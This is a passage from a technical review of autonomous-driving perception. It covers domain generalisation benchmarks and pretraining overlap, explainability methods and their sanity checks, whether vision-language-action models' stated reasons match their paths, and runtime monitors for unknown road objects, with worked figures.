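Here f_i is the output of layer i, a list of numbers for each patch of the image. To compute the correction Δf_i, Rein compares each patch with about 100 learned vectors, called tokens, and mixes the tokens according to how well they match the patch. A patch showing pavement can therefore get a different correction from one showing a bicycle. Rein adds about 3 million trainable weights to the backbone, and it raised the average to 64.3.

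Its successors differ mainly in which weights they allow to change. SoMA, by Yun and colleagues, uses singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into components ordered by strength. It retrains only the 16 weakest, on the assumption that the strong ones hold the general knowledge, and does not change the earliest layers. *Rein++* (2025) extends Rein to domain adaptation. *Hierarchical Prompt Injector for Domain Generalization Segmentation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines DINOv2 with a model that links images to text, and gives it three short descriptions of each class, such as the front, side and rear of a vehicle. If a parked van hides the front of a car, the description of the car's rear may still match. Its reported average is 70.6 when trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones. The spectral method in the table's last row also combines two frozen models,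 then suppresses the smooth, large-scale variations in their features, which light and weather tend to cause.

These averages can rise even when scores fall for the classes that matter most. In Wei and colleagues' breakdown by class for Cityscapes, Rein averages 66.4 with DINOv2, compared with 63.7 for full retraining. The gain comes from classes such as pavement (44.5 to 59.1) and truck (52.5 to 64.3). The score for pedestrians falls from 75.8 to 73.9, and the score for riders from 48.2 to 43.3. Both also fall with the other pretrained model in the breakdown. IoU counts pixels, so these lower scores do not necessarily mean that Rein misses more people, but a safety engineer would want to find out before accepting the model with the higher average.

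### Does plain training do as well?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that many published gains came from careful tuning. Researchers have no obvious way to choose settings such as the learning rate without data from the target domain, and some did not explain in their papers how they chose them. If they pick the settings that score best on the target domain, they are no longer testing on an unseen domain.

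"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares nine reimplemented algorithms, including plain training on the pooled data, on seven image collections. Each algorithm got 20 random combinations of settings and the same three rules for choosing among them. The first rule uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The third may check the test domain, and the researchers do not consider it a valid benchmark. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

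Plain training matched the specialised methods. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. Part of that lead may come from using a larger network than most earlier papers did. The plain training also included random cropping and colour changes, which is a mild way of randomising appearance. None of the seven collections tests driving.

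Newer results support the finding in part. When Wei and colleagues added three older specialised methods to a fully retrained DINOv2, the average fell from 61.7 to between 60.4 and 61.6. On ACDC, Yun and colleagues got 77.7 by retraining the whole model and 77.6 with Rein. Tuning still matters a great deal. LoRA, a general method for retraining a model with few new weights, averaged 62.7 in the tests by Wei and colleagues. Yun and colleagues used the same pretrained model and data sets but gave LoRA more weights, and it averaged 66.9, beating two methods designed for domain generalisation.

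Specialised methods have an advantage when the shift is large. In their own comparison from GTA5 to real images, Yun and colleagues got 64.4 by retraining the whole model and 68.3 with SoMA. Progress since then is hard to establish, because *GIFT* (2026) beats SoMA on three of the five transfers in the table above but trails it by more than three points on the other two. The finding from 2020 therefore no longer holds as a general rule, but the choice of pretrained model has made a bigger difference than any method for adapting it.

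### Have pretrained models really seen no target data?

Wei and colleagues say they achieved one of their Cityscapes results "without accessing any real urban-scene datasets". This is true of the fine-tuning but not of the pretraining. According to *DINOv2* (2023), the developers sorted a large pool of web pictures into 100,000 clusters, found the clusters that matched the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, and added a million pictures from those clusters to the pretraining data. They also included 1.4 million street-level images from Mapillary, though from a different collection than the one used as a benchmark.

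*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes DINOv2's data as "closely aligned with downstream classic vision evaluation tasks". *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a newer collection of 161 million images that continues this practice, again using Cityscapes as a starting point for the search.

The model was not trained on Cityscapes images or labels. But using unlabelled target images to choose training data is closer to adaptation than to generalisation. BDD100K and ACDC are cleaner tests because they are not on the list of data sets that DINOv2's developers used to search for training images. This may explain why scores on BDD100K now trail those on Cityscapes by about nine points, compared with four in 2021, though BDD100K could also be harder for other reasons.

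How well a model handles a type of image can depend heavily on whether it saw similar images in training. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, does well on drawings and other renditions, and many researchers took this as a sign of generalisation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed renditions from the training data, leaving 57 million natural images, and a CLIP model trained on these did much worse on renditions.

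Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how well CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to perfect on strongly matched images but could be almost zero on weakly matched ones. Every method they tested did poorly on the weakly matched images, and recent methods did no better on these images than older ones. They studied the classification of single objects, so the result may not fully apply to street scenes.

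A manufacturer has no reason to object to a model that was trained on pictures of Oslo, but such training can make test results harder to interpret. If a model was trained on web images, good results on a famous public data set may reflect how much of the web resembles that data set. They are weak evidence of how well the model will detect a local type of delivery tricycle that few people photograph. Fresh recordings from the new city are better evidence.

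### 3D detection across sensors and countries

A 3D detector's performance depends on the sensor as well as the place. If a lidar spreads 64 beams over 27 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 0.3 metres apart at a distance of 40 metres, and five or six of them hit a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall. With 32 beams over 40 degrees, the spacing is 0.9 metres and only about two beams hit the same pedestrian. A detector trained on the denser pattern may then miss the pedestrian.

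Cameras have a similar problem because camera-based detectors estimate distance partly from apparent size. If a new car model has a lens with a 20% shorter focal length, a pedestrian at 40 metres looks as small as one at 50 metres did in training. Unless the software corrects for the lens, the detector may place the pedestrian 10 metres too far away, causing the car to brake too late.

Vehicles also differ in size between countries. Suppose a detector trained on European cars draws boxes around American pickup trucks, and the boxes are 12% too small in length, width and height. The IoU is then at most 0.88³, or 0.68, so every box fails the common threshold of 0.7. The average precision for these trucks would be zero even though the detector found all of them. If the boxes are centred correctly, the rear of a 5.8-metre truck appears about 35 centimetres too far away, which a normal safety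 margin would cover. A developer who moves a detector to another country should therefore count missed vehicles separately from badly sized boxes.

Some of these shifts are easy to reduce. Developers can delete beams from their training scans to imitate a sparser lidar, or rescale the vehicles in those scans to match typical sizes in the target country. Rescaling requires vehicle size statistics from that country, so it is a modest form of adaptation.

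### Limiting the ODD and extending it place by place

A safety engineer can avoid most of this uncertainty by letting the car drive only where evidence exists. The ODD starts small, perhaps as part of one city in dry weather, and the developers extend it one step at a time. For a new city, they might proceed like this:

1. List what differs from the places already permitted, such as signs, road markings, vehicle types, weather and the height of the winter sun.
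2. Send out cars with human drivers to record all of these, and label part of the recordings.
3. Run the existing model on the labelled part without retraining it, and check each requirement separately.
4. Where it fails, add local training data or exclude the condition from the ODD.
5. Test the new version on local recordings that nobody used for training, and again in every city already permitted.

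Repeating the tests in the old cities matters because retraining can make a model worse elsewhere. Yun and colleagues took a Rein model trained on three synthetic data sets and continued training it on a sixteenth of the Cityscapes training images, about 186 of them. Its score on Cityscapes rose from 78.4 to 82.6, but its score on Mapillary fell from 74.5 to 73.7.

Robotaxi operators generally enter cities in similar stages. Human drivers first collect recordings and data for a detailed map. The software then drives under supervision, later carries employees without a driver, and finally carries the public, often in a limited area. Operators tend to add freeways and snow later. They can also reverse an expansion, as Waymo did when it restricted its cars after the flood in San Antonio and later withdrew them from freeways.

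The freeway closures also show a weakness of this approach. A permit for "freeways in California" covers everything that happens on them, including ramp closures and rolling roadblocks, but a company can log many ordinary test miles without encountering either. Conditions also change after approval. A new type of scooter can appear within months in a city where the company tested thoroughly, so the car still needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

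### Good on average, or proven where permitted

Written in the same notation, the two goals look like this:

Research: make the average of R_d(f) over the test domains as small as possible.

Safety: show with stated confidence that R_d(f) ≤ r for every domain d in the ODD.

The safety limit r applies to one requirement, such as the rate of missed pedestrians, and may be stricter in some domains than in others. One of the nine algorithms in the study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz comes close to this goal by giving more weight during training to domains with larger errors. But this only improves performance in the worst training domain and doesn't prove anything about performance in a new one.

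Safety and research goals can favour different models. The spectral method from 2026 averages 72.3 over snow, night and fog in ACDC, while SoMA, trained on images of the same size, averages 71.2. But SoMA leads by 61.7 to 57.9 at night and by 77.3 to 75.3 in snow. If the scores are comparable, the spectral method has the higher average only because it does better in fog. SoMA would be the better choice for a manufacturer whose ODD includes night and snow but excludes fog, provided it is good enough to use at all.

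Showing that a model performs well "anywhere" would also require testing in far more places than researchers use. If a model passes in three cities picked at random, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would pass in at least 37% of all such cities (0.05^(1/3) = 0.37). To show that it would pass in at least 95% of them, it would have to pass in all of 59 randomly picked cities. An operator that serves five cities can test in all five and doesn't need to show that the model works elsewhere.

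Testing five cities separately against a limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 would take about 150,000 independent encounters without a miss. Much of the evidence from one city probably applies in others, since a pedestrian in Phoenix looks much like one in neighbouring Tempe. Developers who reuse evidence have to argue which of it applies and why, and an assessor may reasonably demand new data for anything on the list of differences.

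Better generalisation makes it cheaper to prepare a perception model for a new city, because the model needs fewer local recordings and less retraining. It also protects people when conditions change suddenly in a city a company has already approved. But the company still has to test the model in each new city before carrying passengers there.

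## Asking for explanations and checking them

Tests in a new city can show that a detector misses more pedestrians there, but they usually don't show why. The cause might be winter clothing, tram tracks or the lens, and each needs a different fix. An explanation of the detector's behavior can point to the cause and save months of recording. But an explanation can be convincing and still wrong, so developers have to test it too.

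### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A developer wants to find the cause of a defect, such as a detector that keeps missing people on one bridge. An assessor wants to know whether the developer's argument holds for all pedestrians, not just the ten examples presented. After a crash, an investigator has to find out which part of the system failed. A passenger whose robotaxi stops in a tunnel mostly wants to know whether to stay inside.

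Each of these needs can become a requirement with a pass mark, unlike "the model shall be explainable", which nobody can test. The figures in the table are invented.

| Who | Question | Requirement that can be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What causes these misses? | Colleagues plant a different defect in each of 20 detectors. Engineers who do not know the defects must identify at least 18 from the explanations. |
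| Assessor | Does the detector respond to the pedestrian or to her surroundings? | For each type of background in the ODD, replacing the background may turn at most 1 detection in 1,000 into a miss. |
| Investigator | Which stage failed? | From the stored data alone, an investigator must reproduce the last 30 seconds and name the failed stage in 95 of 100 staged failures. |
| Passenger | Why did the car stop, and what should I do? | The car must give the reason within 10 seconds. It must match the recorded cause, and 9 in 10 test passengers must understand it. |

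Investigators mostly need good records. In Tempe, they learned more about the failure by following the changing classifications second by second than they would have from a picture of what the network responded to.

### How the main methods work

A saliency map shows which pixels a model's output depends on. The method takes a trained model, one image and one output, such as the score S for "pedestrian". In the simplest version, a program computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel x changed slightly:

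E(x) = ∂S/∂x

If S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the map shows the first pixel 30 times as strongly as the second. Among the variants of this method, gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, and Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map.

These maps are less useful for detectors. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) points out that the map for a detected object typically resembles the box or outline the model has already produced. A missed pedestrian has no box, so the developer has to choose the place where the detector should have found her and ask why the score there was low.

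Concept-based analysis distributes the score over the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels. The program then finds the images in which each feature contributed most, and a person looks at them and names the feature, for example "legs" or "white stripes". The output is a list of concepts, each with a relevance score and a heatmap. The names are guesses, and a feature called "legs" may also respond to bollards.

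Prototypes summarise what is normal for a class. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compute them in three steps:

1. For every training image of a class, list the relevance of each concept. Call this list ν.
2. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to these lists. The centre μ of each distribution is a prototype, so one class can have several.
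3. For a new image, compute how likely its list is under the mixture, and subtract the nearest prototype: Δ = ν − μ.

A large positive value in Δ means the model relied on a concept more than usual. In one picture of a flamingo, for example, the model relied more on water and less on red than it normally does for flamingos.

All these methods analyse a finished model, but developers can also build a model whose intermediate results a person can read. The detector in *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* draws boxes around pedestrians and also segments their body parts, so an engineer can check whether it found the legs.

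A vision-language-action model (VLA) often outputs its path along with a sentence such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". This is the easiest explanation to read. But some designs compute the sentence and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the sentence, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models.

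### A detector that relies on crosswalks

A detector can learn that pedestrians tend to appear on sidewalks and crosswalks, and then rely on these surroundings. Panigrahi and Liu, in *COS429 Report*, studied this using Faster R-CNN and a public pedestrian data set. They masked parts of the images to see which cues mattered, focusing on sidewalks and crosswalks. They then reweighted the training loss to reduce the detector's dependence on both, and report better results. This appears to be a student project, so it is weak evidence about detectors in cars, but the method is sound.

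In an invented example, a manufacturer's detector finds 97% of 10,000 test pedestrians. Concept analysis shows that "white stripes" is the most relevant concept in a third of the correct detections, which suggests that the detector relies on crosswalks. To check, the engineers test it on 200 images of people on crosswalks, and it detects a pedestrian in 196. When they paint out the stripes, it does so in only 150. When they instead paint out an equal area of plain road, it does so in 191, so the editing itself explains little of the drop to 150. When they erase the people and leave the stripes, the detector still reports a pedestrian in 24 images.

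The overall score would hardly have revealed this if few of the test pedestrians were crossing away from a crosswalk. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, although the NTSB attributed that crash to other causes. The engineers would now add recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks, retrain the detector, and repeat the edited tests and a test on new recordings.

Prototypes have exposed similar behaviour in real image classifiers. Dreyer and colleagues found that the most characteristic concept for the ImageNet class "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark. They also found a cluster of cartons with cats inside, for which the model used the cat's features as evidence of a carton. They did not test driving data.

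### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A saliency map that highlights the pedestrian looks right to a person even if it doesn't depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this dependence. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map after each layer. If the map describes what the network has learned, it should change substantially. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

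The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input changed numerically, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. An edge detector, which has no training, produced very similar pictures, which suggests that some of the maps mostly showed where the image had edges.

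*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing these tests as a necessary condition. A map may depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. For detectors, a pass could mean even less. If the map mostly reproduces the predicted box, randomising the network changes the map by changing the box, but the map still doesn't show why the detector drew the box there.

Later tests check whether the highlighted parts matter. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test that removes the most salient pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the map is right, accuracy should drop sharply. Retraining avoids a problem with simple masking, where the model may fail only because it has never seen a grey patch. Dreyer and colleagues switched off the concepts that their prototypes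 ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. Ranking concepts by relevance did slightly better on all three networks than ranking them by how strongly they were active, with scores of 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4 compared with 11.9, 12.5 and 6.3.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It is an easy first check for a safety argument. A developer who submits saliency maps as evidence should at least show that the maps change when the network changes.

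### A pedestrian detector designed to be interpretable

In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) started from DO-178C, the safety standard for aircraft software. It requires engineers to break each high-level requirement into smaller ones and trace these to the code. An ordinary neural network has no parts to which they could trace a requirement such as "recognise a pedestrian", so the team built CSPP, a detector that has such parts.

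CSPP first converts the image into a grid and describes each cell with 256 numbers. It compares each description with four learned prototypes of a pedestrian's centre. If d is the distance to a prototype, the similarity is

s = log((d + 1) / (d + 0.0001))

which is about 2.4 for a distance of 0.1 and 0.7 for a distance of 1. A weighted combination of the four similarities determines the confidence. Training pulls the descriptions of pedestrians towards the prototypes and pushes the background away. An engineer can therefore see how much each prototype contributed to a detection, and for a missed pedestrian can measure how far her description was from each of them.

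The team wrote six low-level requirements, for instance that a description shall learn features of a pedestrian's centre, and traced each one to prototypes, layers or code. The detector, CSPP, was also reasonably accurate. On clearly visible pedestrians in the CityPersons data set, its miss rate, averaged over several rates of false detections, was 13.78%. The paper reports the miss rate of the comparable detector without prototypes as 14.90% in the results table but 15.52% in the text. The full version of that detector, with two refinements the team left out, had a miss rate of 11.00%. Interpretability evidently need not reduce accuracy much, though these figures don't show whether CSPP would benefit equally from the refinements.

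The evidence that the requirements are met is much weaker. The researchers plotted the descriptions from 16 images and found that correct detections clustered around the prototypes, while misses and false detections fell between them. They acknowledge that a safety argument would need measurable test cases. The part of the network that computes the 256 numbers also remains opaque. If these numbers encode white stripes as well as people, an engineer could trace a detection exactly to prototype 3 and still not know that the detector relies on the crosswalk. A useful next test would be to paint out the stripes and measure how much the description changes.

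### Do a VLA's reasons determine its path?

A model's stated reasons can improve its driving without being true. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. In the paper's human evaluation of a leading driving model, better reasons did not consistently go with greater improvement in the path. The paper's proposed method raised faithfulness by 4% over current alignment training and by 18% over training on path errors alone. An investigator needs faithful reasoning, even though functional reasoning can be enough for a research group competing on driving scores.

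Researchers usually score the sentence against a reference answer and the path against a recorded drive. A model can do well on both even if its sentence and path are unrelated. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore edited the text generated by four VLAs and observed the path each model computed from the edited version. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless tokens, or changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". As a control, they reworded the text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the rewording from the results.

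To judge how large an effect was, they compared it with the effect of blanking the cameras. The first two columns below give the average change in the path as a percentage of that camera-blanking effect. The last column shows how often the car's unedited path ended on the side stated in its own text.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Announced side matches path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
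| ORION | 7% | −1% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA and ORION were affected more by whether there was text than by its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the content most consistently, but even reversing the decision in the text moved its path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. A weak response to the text can be safe. If someone inserts "the road is clear" while a pedestrian is visible in the images, the car should ignore the text and brake. But if the car can ignore the text, the text is poor evidence of why the car braked.

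In the last column, both Alpamayo models matched their announced direction about as often as a coin toss would, but this may exaggerate the mismatch. Their text often describes small movements within a lane, and on a road that bends left, a car that nudges right round a lorry may still end up to the left of where it was heading. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), on checking reasons against paths during driving, describes this difficulty of comparing reasons that refer to the scene with a path given as a list of coordinates. AutoVLA's good result may overstate how much its text influences its path, because the model receives a driving instruction that may determine both.

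Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase objects that the models had named in their reasons, such as a stopped truck. In 425 such cases across three models, the new text no longer cited the missing object. This is encouraging because it shows the text depends on the images. But the new path did not always match the new text. The team gives examples of this mismatch but does not report how often it occurred.

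*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which objects matter to the car. It divides the objects in each scene into those that affect the car now (a green light), those that soon could (a pedestrian beside the crosswalk) and those that are irrelevant (a parked van). The best of the 13 models tested answered 70.6% of the 7,285 questions correctly, against 45.8% for guessing. Four did worse than guessing, although the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. Across the models, the share of correct answers was almost unrelated to the error in the predicted path (a correlation of −0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

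In one scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasons with contradictory ones, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. In their larger test, Manalu and colleagues found a modest average effect for the same model. Both results can be true, since an average can include many scenes in which nothing changes. An assessor should therefore not generalise from a single demonstration, whether or not the path changes in it.

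### What happens to the reasons in fog

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a VLA's reasons change when its camera images are poor. Both researchers work at NVIDIA, which developed the model they tested, Alpamayo-R1. They altered each of 1,996 recorded scenes in eight ways: four strengths of noise, a darker image, a brighter image, and fog with a visibility of about 500 or 100 metres. For each of the 15,968 altered scenes, they compared the model's sentence and path with those from the clean images. They counted a sentence as changed if even one word differed.

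The sentence changed in 34% of cases. The measure of path deviation averaged 21.8 metres in those cases and 4.1 metres when the sentence stayed the same. This measure is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all 64 points of the path, not a distance off course. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives a typical deviation of 2.7 metres per point with a changed sentence and 0.5 metres with an unchanged one. The 5-metre threshold for an unsafe event corresponds to only about 0.6 metres per point, so the paper's comparison with a "multi-lane departure" at motorway speed seems exaggerated.

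The average distance from the human driver's path rose much less, from 2.00 metres on clean images to 2.09 in the denser fog and 2.30 with the strongest noise, so many of the changed paths were not much worse. The random seed was fixed, so the test also did not measure how much the sentence and path would vary on clean images with a different seed.

The content of the changed sentences is more worrying than the averages. In one case, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" became "keep lane", with the stated reason that nothing needed attention. The model no longer detected the car in front, but its wording was as confident as before, so a passenger or remote operator reading it would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

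Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest raising an alarm when the sentence changes. In their tests, the alarm caught 65% of the deviations above the threshold but also went off for 10% of the smaller ones. With the strongest noise, false alarms rose to 27%. A car on the road has no clean image for comparison, so they propose comparing sentences from successive moments, but they have not yet tested this. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 110 to 210 metres.

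Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model drove somewhat better when it gave reasons. Its average error was 2.06 metres when it could generate up to 512 tokens of text, and 2.33 metres when it could generate only one. The improvement may not come from the content of the reasons, because longer text also gives the model more computation. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, filling the same model's text with meaningless tokens changed its path by only 0.03 metres more than rewording did, whereas deleting the text changed it by 0.22 metres. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having text at all. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between sentence and path as a correlation, and say that certification has to address this gap.

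### Can anyone argue that an opaque model is safe?

Feifel and colleagues think that existing safety standards do not suit networks that nobody can interpret. There are so many possible images that tests of inputs and outputs cover very few of them, and general assumptions about the rest are hard to justify when those assumptions depend on pixel values. In their view, an assessor needs to know how the detector works to judge whether it will work on images it has not been tested on. The evidence would be requirements traced to parts of the network, with a measurable test for each part.

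The opposing argument is that safety depends on what the car does. Regulators approve some medicines on the results of trials without fully knowing how they work, and driving examiners judge learners by how they drive. Explanations may also do harm, because an assessor who sees a map centred on a pedestrian may ask for fewer tests. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites findings that many methods produced sensible-looking maps for a network trained on random labels. Someone who holds this view would accept, as evidence of safety, enough independent encounters without a miss in every condition of the ODD (about 30,000 for a limit of one miss in 10,000), with new tests after each update.

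The crosswalk detector is a problem for this second view. If the testers had not thought of "crossing away from a crosswalk" as a separate condition, they could have collected 30,000 encounters and learned little about it. The first view also has a problem, because an assessor who knows that a detector responds to legs still does not know how often it misses someone in a long coat. The assessor needs that rate to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and can get it only from tests.

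An experiment could settle part of the dispute by giving two teams the same detectors, with the same hidden defects, and the same budget, but letting only one team use explanations. If that team found more of the defects that cause misses on new recordings, those who rely on testing would have good reason to adopt explanation methods. Otherwise, requiring explanations would be hard to justify. None of the studies described here included such a comparison.

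For now, explanations are more useful for deciding what to test than for proving that a detector is safe. In the crosswalk example, engineers got the idea of painting out the stripes from concept analysis, but the evidence was the 46 lost detections, which an assessor can accept without trusting concept analysis. Similarly, if a VLA gives "pedestrian ahead" as its reason for braking, an assessor can ask the developer to erase the pedestrian from the images and check whether the car still brakes.

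## Noticing unknown objects and failing perception while driving

Developers cannot record and test everything a car will encounter. An armchair may fall off a lorry, a deer may stand in the road, or the detector may miss a pedestrian for an unknown reason. A runtime monitor is software that checks the perception model during the drive and raises an alarm when the model's output seems unreliable. The alarm must come early enough for the car to react, and false alarms must be rare enough that the car does not keep braking unnecessarily.

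### Objects that are not on the list

Segmentation models can only assign classes from a fixed list, often of about 19. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that labels an armchair on the road as part of the road. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows one that labels a chair as "other-vehicle" with high certainty. The second mistake is less dangerous because a planner avoids vehicles but may route the car over an object labeled as road. An object detector with a fixed class list may output no box for an unknown object.

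Objects like these are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the training data. They are rare on any one trip but common across a country. Nekrasov and colleagues cite figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research body, linking road debris to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. A class for "other objects" helps only a little, because it will contain only objects that developers happened to record, such as benches and rubbish bins.

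The model's confidence is a poor alarm because of how the model computes it. For each class i, the network produces a raw output f_i, and a formula called softmax turns these outputs into probabilities:

p_i = e^(f_i) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

The K probabilities always add up to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these". If a lidar point gets raw outputs of 12 for road, 7 for vehicle and 7 for vegetation, the probability of road is 98.7%. A point on an armchair might get 2, −3 and −3. The evidence for road is far weaker, but the probability is still 98.7%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs.

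### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all detections with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the detections into groups by confidence, and then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

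where n_b is the number of detections in group b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 540 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 180 (60%) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 50 (50%) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.08, so the detector's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. Developers can often reduce this gap by rescaling the confidences on held-out data.

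A low expected calibration error (ECE) helps a planner weigh uncertain detections, but it is weak evidence that the car will notice a perception failure. The calculation leaves out missed pedestrians because they have no confidence score. It also leaves out unfamiliar objects, such as armchairs, unless the test set includes them. The ECE can also hide differences among detections with the same confidence. Suppose a detector assigns a confidence of 0.75 to equal numbers of adults and children, and is right about 95% of the adults and 55% of the children. Its average accuracy is 75%, so the calibration gap is zero.

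### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution scores try to measure how unfamiliar an input is. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One common score is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p_i · log p_i, which is high when the model hesitates between classes. It cannot separate the two points in the softmax example, because their probabilities are identical. The energy score uses the raw outputs instead:

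E = −log(e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

The energy score is −12.0 for the ordinary road point and −2.0 for the armchair, so a threshold of −7 would separate them. Both scores need only one run of the network and almost no extra computing. But energy helps only if the network's raw outputs are low for unknown objects, and often they aren't.

An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately for the same task. The networks should agree on familiar inputs, so disagreement suggests that an input is unfamiliar. Running three networks takes three times as much computing as running one, so the car needs more hardware or gets results more slowly. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble using only one network. It switches off random parts of the network, runs it many times and measures how much the answers vary.

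### Results on road anomaly benchmarks

Early benchmarks for unknown objects on the road used single camera images. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, has one set of 110 images from the web and another of 412 images with staged obstacles. Spotting the Unexpected (STU), which Nekrasov and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025, added lidar. They drove a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards at up to 50 km/h. One person placed the objects on quiet roads while two others watched for traffic. Two of the 70 sequences with anomalies show objects the team came across in ordinary traffic. The team checked that none of the objects belonged to a type in the training data.

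Two of the measures, average precision (AP) and FPR@95, apply to single lidar points. AP works as it does for detectors. FPR@95 is the share of ordinary points that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the points on unknown objects. The last column is for whole objects and is calculated from the published scores. It shows how many false objects a method reports for every 100 real ones.

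| Method | Computing per scan | AP | FPR@95 | Found, per 100 unknown objects | False objects, per 100 unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw output | One run | 0.95% | 81.5% | 26 | About 2,300 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 runs of the last part of the network | 0.11% | 82.4% | 2 | About 130 |
| Ensemble | Three networks | 5.17% | 58.1% | 17 | About 200 |
| Extra class for unlabelled objects | One run | 3.92% | 78.6% | 18 | About 310 |
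| Li and colleagues, 2026 | One run with a small added module | 61.31% | 3.3% | 26 | About 40 |

The ensemble was the best 2025 method on most measures but was still far from usable. Nekrasov and colleagues explain that the individual networks are often highly confident that an unknown object belongs to a familiar class, so their predictions agree but are wrong. The ensemble in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also assigns high anomaly probabilities to many points on roads and buildings.

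Li and colleagues improved the results mainly by training on artificial unknown objects. Their program selects a patch of road in an ordinary scan, lifts some of its points to form an irregular lump and labels the lump as unknown. The network also learns to adjust its score by class, because a scan contains far more road than bicycles. On the validation set, the full method reached an AP of 74.2%, which fell to 58.7% without the adjustment. Training only on real unlabelled objects, such as rubbish bins, gave an AP of 2.1%. The method barely affected the segmentation quality of ordinary classes, but adding an extra class for unlabelled objects roughly halved it.

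They describe their result as more than ten times the previous best. However, their comparison omits the method that Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had presented five months earlier in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so the improvement was probably smaller.

Even with an FPR@95 of a few per cent, a vehicle that braked for every flagged point would never get moving, because false points far outnumber correct ones. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), a newer method that combines lidar with cameras, the validation set contains 193,879,969 lidar points in 1,960 scans, and only 87,499 of them, about one in 2,200, lie on unknown objects. Li and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 1.43% on this set, which corresponds to roughly 1,400 false points and 42 correct ones per scan.

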